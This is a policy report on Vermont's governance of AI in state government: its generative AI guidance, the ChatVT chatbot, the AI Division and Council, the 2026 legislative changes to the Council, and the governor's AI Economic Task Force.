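The 2024 guidance on generative AI applies the code and the January guidelines to employees' everyday work. Employees need a supervisor's approval to use these tools and may not enter non-public data into public ones. ChatVT is an alternative to the public tools that keeps prompts, processing and data in the state's own cloud environment.

The guidance also bases citation on how much of a text AI produced. Raiche advises telling users when AI assistance accounts for more than 20% of the material, according to GovLoop, a website for government employees. The threshold spares employees from disclosing minor corrections, but it is a poor measure of risk. A ten-page report with one statistic invented by AI would fall far below 20%, so employees still need to check the content, whatever its share of AI text. ADS makes the same point in its inventory entry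 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which refers to tests that highlight "the need for content review".

Since the guidance came out, ChatVT has also gained the ability to search documents and use other software tools, according to ADS's 2026 report. A citation rule works for a paragraph in a letter but helps little when a chatbot takes an action in another program, where the supervisor's approval and the January guidelines matter more.

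Council members disagreed about how the rule on machine translation should apply in emergencies. A mistranslated evacuation notice could send people toward danger, but an accurate notice could come too late if the state had to wait for a human translator. The problem is likely to be worst for languages with few speakers in Vermont, because translators are harder to find and state employees are less able to check the software's translations. Davis and Raiche report that the final standard included an expanded protocol for using several languages during emergencies. They list no later edition of this guidance or the January guidelines, so the 2024 versions were apparently still current in September 2025.

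### What is binding, and who complies

The three documents have different legal force. The code comes closest to a general rule for agencies, because it sets minimum requirements and the Act provides for ADS to adopt it, but the Act sets no penalty for breaking it. The January 2024 guidelines have less force, because the Act called only for a recommended policy, the Council cannot make rules, and the legislature has not written the three conditions into the statute. The Act does not require agencies to follow the guidelines.

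The generative AI guidance is different because it governs employees. Davis and Raiche call it an "acceptable use standard", although ADS refers to "guidelines" in the inventory. The state can enforce a workplace standard through supervisors, as it would a rule about email, but the guidance gives residents no new rights.

There is little evidence of compliance. ADS does not report how many systems the Division has approved or rejected, or how many impact assessments, subgroup audits and notices agencies have completed. The inventory has no fields for them. The Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025) still listed a "procurement and monitoring process" for AI in state government as something for the Division to develop, a year after the guidelines called for monitoring.

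ADS introduced part of that process later in 2025, with an AI disclosure form for state purchases. The form should help the state learn that a product uses AI before signing a contract, when it can still ask for test results, negotiate limits on data or choose another product. ADS has not reported how many vendors have completed the form or whether any answer has changed a purchase. Its 2026 report also does not describe a corresponding process for monitoring systems after purchase.

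## How the Division and the Council have worked, and how the law was changed

The Division has reviewed the AI that the state already has, but it has also spent much of its effort building new tools and encouraging state employees to use them. The Council has remained an adviser. In 2026 the legislature enlarged it from 10 seats to 16, extended it to June 30, 2030, and asked it for two reports on subjects well beyond state government. Neither body gained power to enforce rules.

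### One post inside a larger office

Josiah Raiche was presenting the Council's work by February 2023 and was Chief Data and AI Officer by January 2025. A year later, Miles Latham was Director of Artificial Intelligence, the post that the Act created.

In 2024 the Vermont Agency of Digital Services merged its data and AI offices. It reasoned that AI gives data projects a purpose, and that AI systems need well-managed data to be safe and capable. It wanted the merged office to give every agency new ways to support and automate decisions at lower cost. An organization chart that Combs and Raiche showed legislators in May 2025 lists AI as one of five practices, alongside data, privacy, quality management and "constituent engagement", which includes the state's websites. The merger put the AI staff close to the people who know what data the state holds, which should help with reviews, but it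 also put them in an office that exists largely to deliver software.

The Division still had only one post of its own, and other ADS employees spent part of their time on the rest of its work. In January 2025 the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence warned that a wider, statewide role would require more positions, with skills different from those of ADS's technologists. The use of other employees' time suggests that one post was too few even for the existing duties, though the Council did not say so.

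In 2025, ADS took on apprentices through a program with the company Catalyte. The agency says it recruited nine Vermonters from jobs such as hotel management and retail sales for five months of paid training and a two-year apprenticeship, beginning with data and AI. Six months in, ADS counted seven apprentices and did not explain the difference. Latham credited them with "critical contributions to our ongoing AI work". Trainee technologists can help with technical work, but they are unlikely to supply the policy and legal skills that a wider role would need.

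Funding may become steadier because ADS now lists "AI Governance & Admin" among the core services whose cost it spreads across the executive branch, starting with fiscal year 2027 budgets.

### ChatVT and the push for adoption

The Division calls the chatbot ChatVT its "flagship service". ADS first built ChatVT on OpenAI's GPT-4 and during 2024 added image recognition, knowledge specific to Vermont's government, and retrieval, which lets the chatbot look up relevant documents before answering. Nearly 200 state employees, some of them in pilot programs, were actively using it at the end of 2024, and more than 700 were by December 2025.

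ADS puts the cost of ChatVT at around $1 per user and claims that no other state offers all its employees and contractors unlimited access to a secure, general-purpose AI tool. It does not say what period the $1 covers or whether it includes staff time for building and maintaining the chatbot. Employees who need more can buy commercial products. Use has grown quickly, but only 15% of the state workforce had ever used ChatVT by the end of 2025, a year after ADS set out to make it available to everyone.

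The rest of the Division's work has the same emphasis on adoption. Of the five accomplishments Combs and Raiche listed in May 2025, only the code of ethics is a form of oversight. The others were dozens of pilots, training for more than 300 employees, support during floods, and ChatVT. One of the year's priorities was to "make AI a common part of employees' workflow". During 2025 ADS also tested Microsoft's Copilot and helped the Agency of Transportation and the Department of Liquor and Lottery create jobs focused on AI. By January 2026 it was close to launching an "AI Pilot Factory", in which colleges and companies would help develop experimental systems that the state could later use regularly.

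Section 5022 of the statute describes the Division's task as review. ADS describes it as "overseeing and enabling" the adoption of AI, so it sees the two roles as compatible. There is a good case for that view. Providing ChatVT reduces risk by keeping employees away from public chatbots. Staff who have built such a tool also know how it fails, and other agencies are more likely to bring their plans early to an office that offers help than to one that can only object.

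Adoption is easy to count, and ADS publishes figures on users, pilots and training but none on rejections. An office that promotes AI use also has a reason to be lenient when it reviews whether the state should use a system at all, especially one its own staff built. Having the same office promote and review AI seems sensible for a tool that helps employees draft memos, but for systems that affect residents' benefits or rights, and for anything ADS builds itself, a reviewer outside the agency would be more credible.

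### The Council at work

The Council's leadership has been close to ADS, which may limit its ability to offer an outside view. Its co-chairs in January 2025 were Mark Combs, the chief technology officer of ADS, and Xusana Davis, the state's Executive Director of Racial Equity. ADS also provides the Council's administrative and technical support. Since February 2024 the law has allowed the Council to meet up to once a month.

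In 2024, the Council built on the code of ethics and the guidelines for operating AI systems. It also reviewed regulatory bills from several other states, followed trends in cybercrime that uses AI, and considered what form a Vermont regulator might take.

Public outreach, another of the Council's duties, appears to have been harder. In January 2025 the Council wrote that community engagement would "require additional resources to do meaningfully". ADS reported that in 2025 Vermont presented its work at more than a dozen conferences and that dozens of states asked how it manages data and AI. Those audiences were probably mostly officials and technologists, who are easier to reach than the residents affected by state systems.

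The two bodies and ADS have delivered most of the documents that the Act required, usually on time:

| Document | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First inventory | December 1, 2022 | December 1, 2022 |
| Code of ethics | January 15, 2023 | September 21, 2023 |
| Recommended policy on automated decision systems | January 15, 2024 | January 2024 |
| Report on the future of the Council | January 15, 2025 | January 15, 2025 |
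| Division's report on AI use and its effects | Every January 15 | Unclear |

The Division's yearly report matters most for continuing oversight, because legislators should learn from it how the state's use of AI affects residents. The nearest published equivalents are the Division's chapters in the ADS annual reports of January 28, 2025, and January 20, 2026. These chapters describe tools, projects and numbers of users. Even with the inventory's short entries on impact, they are a poor substitute for the assessment that § 5022 calls for. The Division may have sent legislators separate reports.

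### The Council's advice in January 2025

The legislature had asked whether the Division's work should extend to AI outside state government. The Council proposed that the Division become a "hub" that would collect good practices and a recommended governance framework and share them with businesses and other institutions. It believed the Division could do this without a new law.

On regulation, the Council pointed out that a larger role would probably require money, permanent staff and authority to make rules. It did not recommend where to place regulatory authority, because AI overlaps with privacy, consumer protection, crime and cybersecurity, and approaches to regulating it were still changing. This caution was reasonable for a body supported by a Division with only one position, but it further delayed a question that legislators had already put off until 2025.

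Combs and Raiche went further than the report when they presented it to a House committee that May. The report had recommended guidance and education, with a larger public role as a possible later step. In their slides, they listed extending oversight to "private sector applications" as a key recommendation and invited legislators to consider giving the Division that responsibility.

The Council saw no reason to set an end date for itself. It wanted to be renewed automatically every two years unless the legislature ended it, and to have the power to recommend its own dissolution. It expected its work on state government to be complete once the Division was "no longer inventing new practices, uses, and procedures", which it did not expect soon. If Vermont ever created a regulator for emerging technology, the Council thought it should continue to provide oversight as a separate body, less closely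 tied to the state agencies.

The Council also asked for six more members and for permission to form subcommittees that included outsiders. It proposed further work for the Division, including public engagement and a process for buying and monitoring AI. It gave the Division four questions to start with. Three were about opportunities in education, in "intractable government problems", and in Vermont's workforce and demographic difficulties. The fourth was how the state could set up a regulator.

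### What the legislature changed in 2026

Three acts amended the chapter on the Division and the Council in 2026, and two of them changed the Council. The other, Act 91 (Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel, *An act relating to technical corrections for the 2026 legislative session*, 2026), took effect on April 30. It amended only the section on the Division, most likely to update the list of committees that receive the yearly report.

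The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (H.814, 2026) made the larger changes. The governor signed it on May 18 as Act 101. It added four seats to the Council: a member with experience in health care, one with experience in public education, the State Treasurer, and a member of the governor's choice. It also replaced the Commissioner of Health with the Secretary of Human Services on the Council and moved the Council's end date from 2027 to 2030.

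Act 156, signed on June 17, added the last two seats, for the Director of Professional Regulation and the Executive Director of the Board of Medical Practice. The act, H.816, is the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which deals with mental health services. Its drafters worked from the old list of members, so they labeled the new seats with the same letters that Act 101 had already used for the doctor and the teacher. The published statute keeps all four seats, for a total of 16.

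The legislature followed some of the Council's advice, with different people making the appointments:

| Council's request, January 2025 | Law after the 2026 session |
|---|---|
| A health care member; the Secretary of Human Services appoints | A health care member; the Vermont Medical Society appoints |
| A member for education; the Secretary of Education appoints | A public education member; the teachers' union, Vermont-NEA, appoints |
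| Members for financial regulation, copyright, small business and digital privacy | No dedicated seats |
| Two-year cycle with automatic renewal | Fixed end date in 2030 |
| Two-year terms for appointed members | No terms |
| Power to form subcommittees with outside members | No such provision |

In an April 2026 walk-through of H.814, a Senate committee heard that the Council's existing charge "is not changing here", according to Golden Dome VT (2026), a website that publishes transcripts of legislative meetings. But Brian Cina, who had proposed the original AI commission and also wrote H.814, thought the Council's membership needed to change. At a House committee meeting on March 10, he argued that officials and members appointed by the governor held most of the power on the Council, and that legislators had heard testimony in favor of more public representation (Golden Dome VT, 2026).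 He therefore wrote the bill so that the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, rather than the governor, would appoint the member for ethics and human rights.

Cina said Raiche and Latham had already testified in support of adding a social worker, a doctor and a teacher. Their one concern was losing the governor's existing appointee, whom Cina described as a professor of cybersecurity. Cina suggested giving the governor a member at large so that the professor could stay, and the final act includes that seat. So many other organizations wanted seats that accepting them all would have doubled the size of the Council. Leslie Goldman, a committee member, raised the idea of adding a nurse, since nurses will use AI at the bedside, but the act has no nursing seat. Daisy Berbeco, another member, was uneasy about prescribing a new membership when, as far as Berbeco knew, nobody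 on the committee had sat in on a Council meeting.

The changes reduced the administration's share of Council seats. Six of the original ten seats went to people the governor appoints, compared with six or seven of 16 now, depending on how one counts the head of the Board of Medical Practice. Some of the new members, however, come from professions that new AI rules would affect, and the Council will have to advise on those rules.

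Both acts gave the Council a report to write by January 15, 2027. For Act 101, it must review guidelines on AI from national associations of doctors, social workers and teachers, and research how governments could use AI in public finance and public participation. Its report must recommend any further laws needed on three subjects:

- "neurological rights", such as the privacy of brain data and protection from devices that alter the mind;
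- the use of generative AI by regulated professions;
- the use of AI by health insurers in utilization review, the process of deciding whether a treatment qualifies for coverage.

The Council must also propose pilot projects on public finance and give any reasons for delaying or removing its 2030 end date. Legislators cut most of the detailed provisions on neurological rights from H.814 and assigned some of those subjects to the Council to study.

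The second report, under Act 156, covers how to regulate mental health professionals' use of AI. The act already prohibits companies from offering mental health services to the public through AI unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services. The Attorney General enforces the ban on companies through consumer protection law, and the act makes prohibited use a form of professional misconduct. The legislature chose existing enforcers rather than the Division to oversee this private use of AI, and gave the Council only the report.

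The two assignments extend the Council's work well beyond the government's own use of AI, although the permanent duties of the Council and the Division are still limited to state systems. Neither act provides money or staff for the work, and both reports are due on the same day as the Division's annual report.

### The governor's AI Economic Task Force

On the day he signed Act 101, Governor Phil Scott issued an executive order creating a separate body, the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Task Force, to study how AI is changing the state's economy and recommend action on jobs, investment and policy. Its chair is Neale Lunderville, who has led the utility Vermont Gas. Its co-chairs are Denise Reilly-Hughes, the Secretary of Digital Services, and Lindsay Kurrle, the Secretary of Commerce and Community Development.

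The governor's announcement, in Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce*, describes three working groups. One will produce an "AI readiness framework" by the end of 2026, another a toolkit for small employers, and the third a community guide and a map of AI's impact on Vermont's towns. According to the University of Vermont (UVM), its vice president for research, Kirk Dombrowski, chairs the framework group.

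The announcement presents the Task Force as a complement to the Council, which it says governs AI use within state government. That overstates the role of the Council, which can only advise. The two bodies' work also overlaps, because the Task Force's first assignment concerned state government. Within 90 days it was to work with Reilly-Hughes to identify up to five ways AI could help state employees serve Vermonters better, and to design training for agency leaders. In an interview for *A new body will recommend how state government and Vermont businesses could adopt AI* (Weinstein, 2026), Lunderville declined to suggest specific uses but thought AI could take over some "low-value work" in towns that rely on volunteers and part-time clerks. ADS pointed to ChatVT and an invoice-processing tool as successes so far.

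Scott named 18 members on August 6, ten days before the 90 days ran out. No recommendations have appeared in news coverage since then, so the Task Force may be late with its list of priorities or may have delivered it without publicity.

The Task Force's website gives it a broader assignment that includes the use of AI in state government and possible state regulation, according to Middlebury College's *AJ Vasiliou Named to Governor's AI Task Force*. That wording closely resembles the 2018 Task Force's assignment and may have been carried over from it. Even the narrower assignment creates work for the Division, which would have to review any new systems that state agencies adopt as a result. Reilly-Hughes, who is helping to choose those priorities, also heads the agency that would do the reviews.
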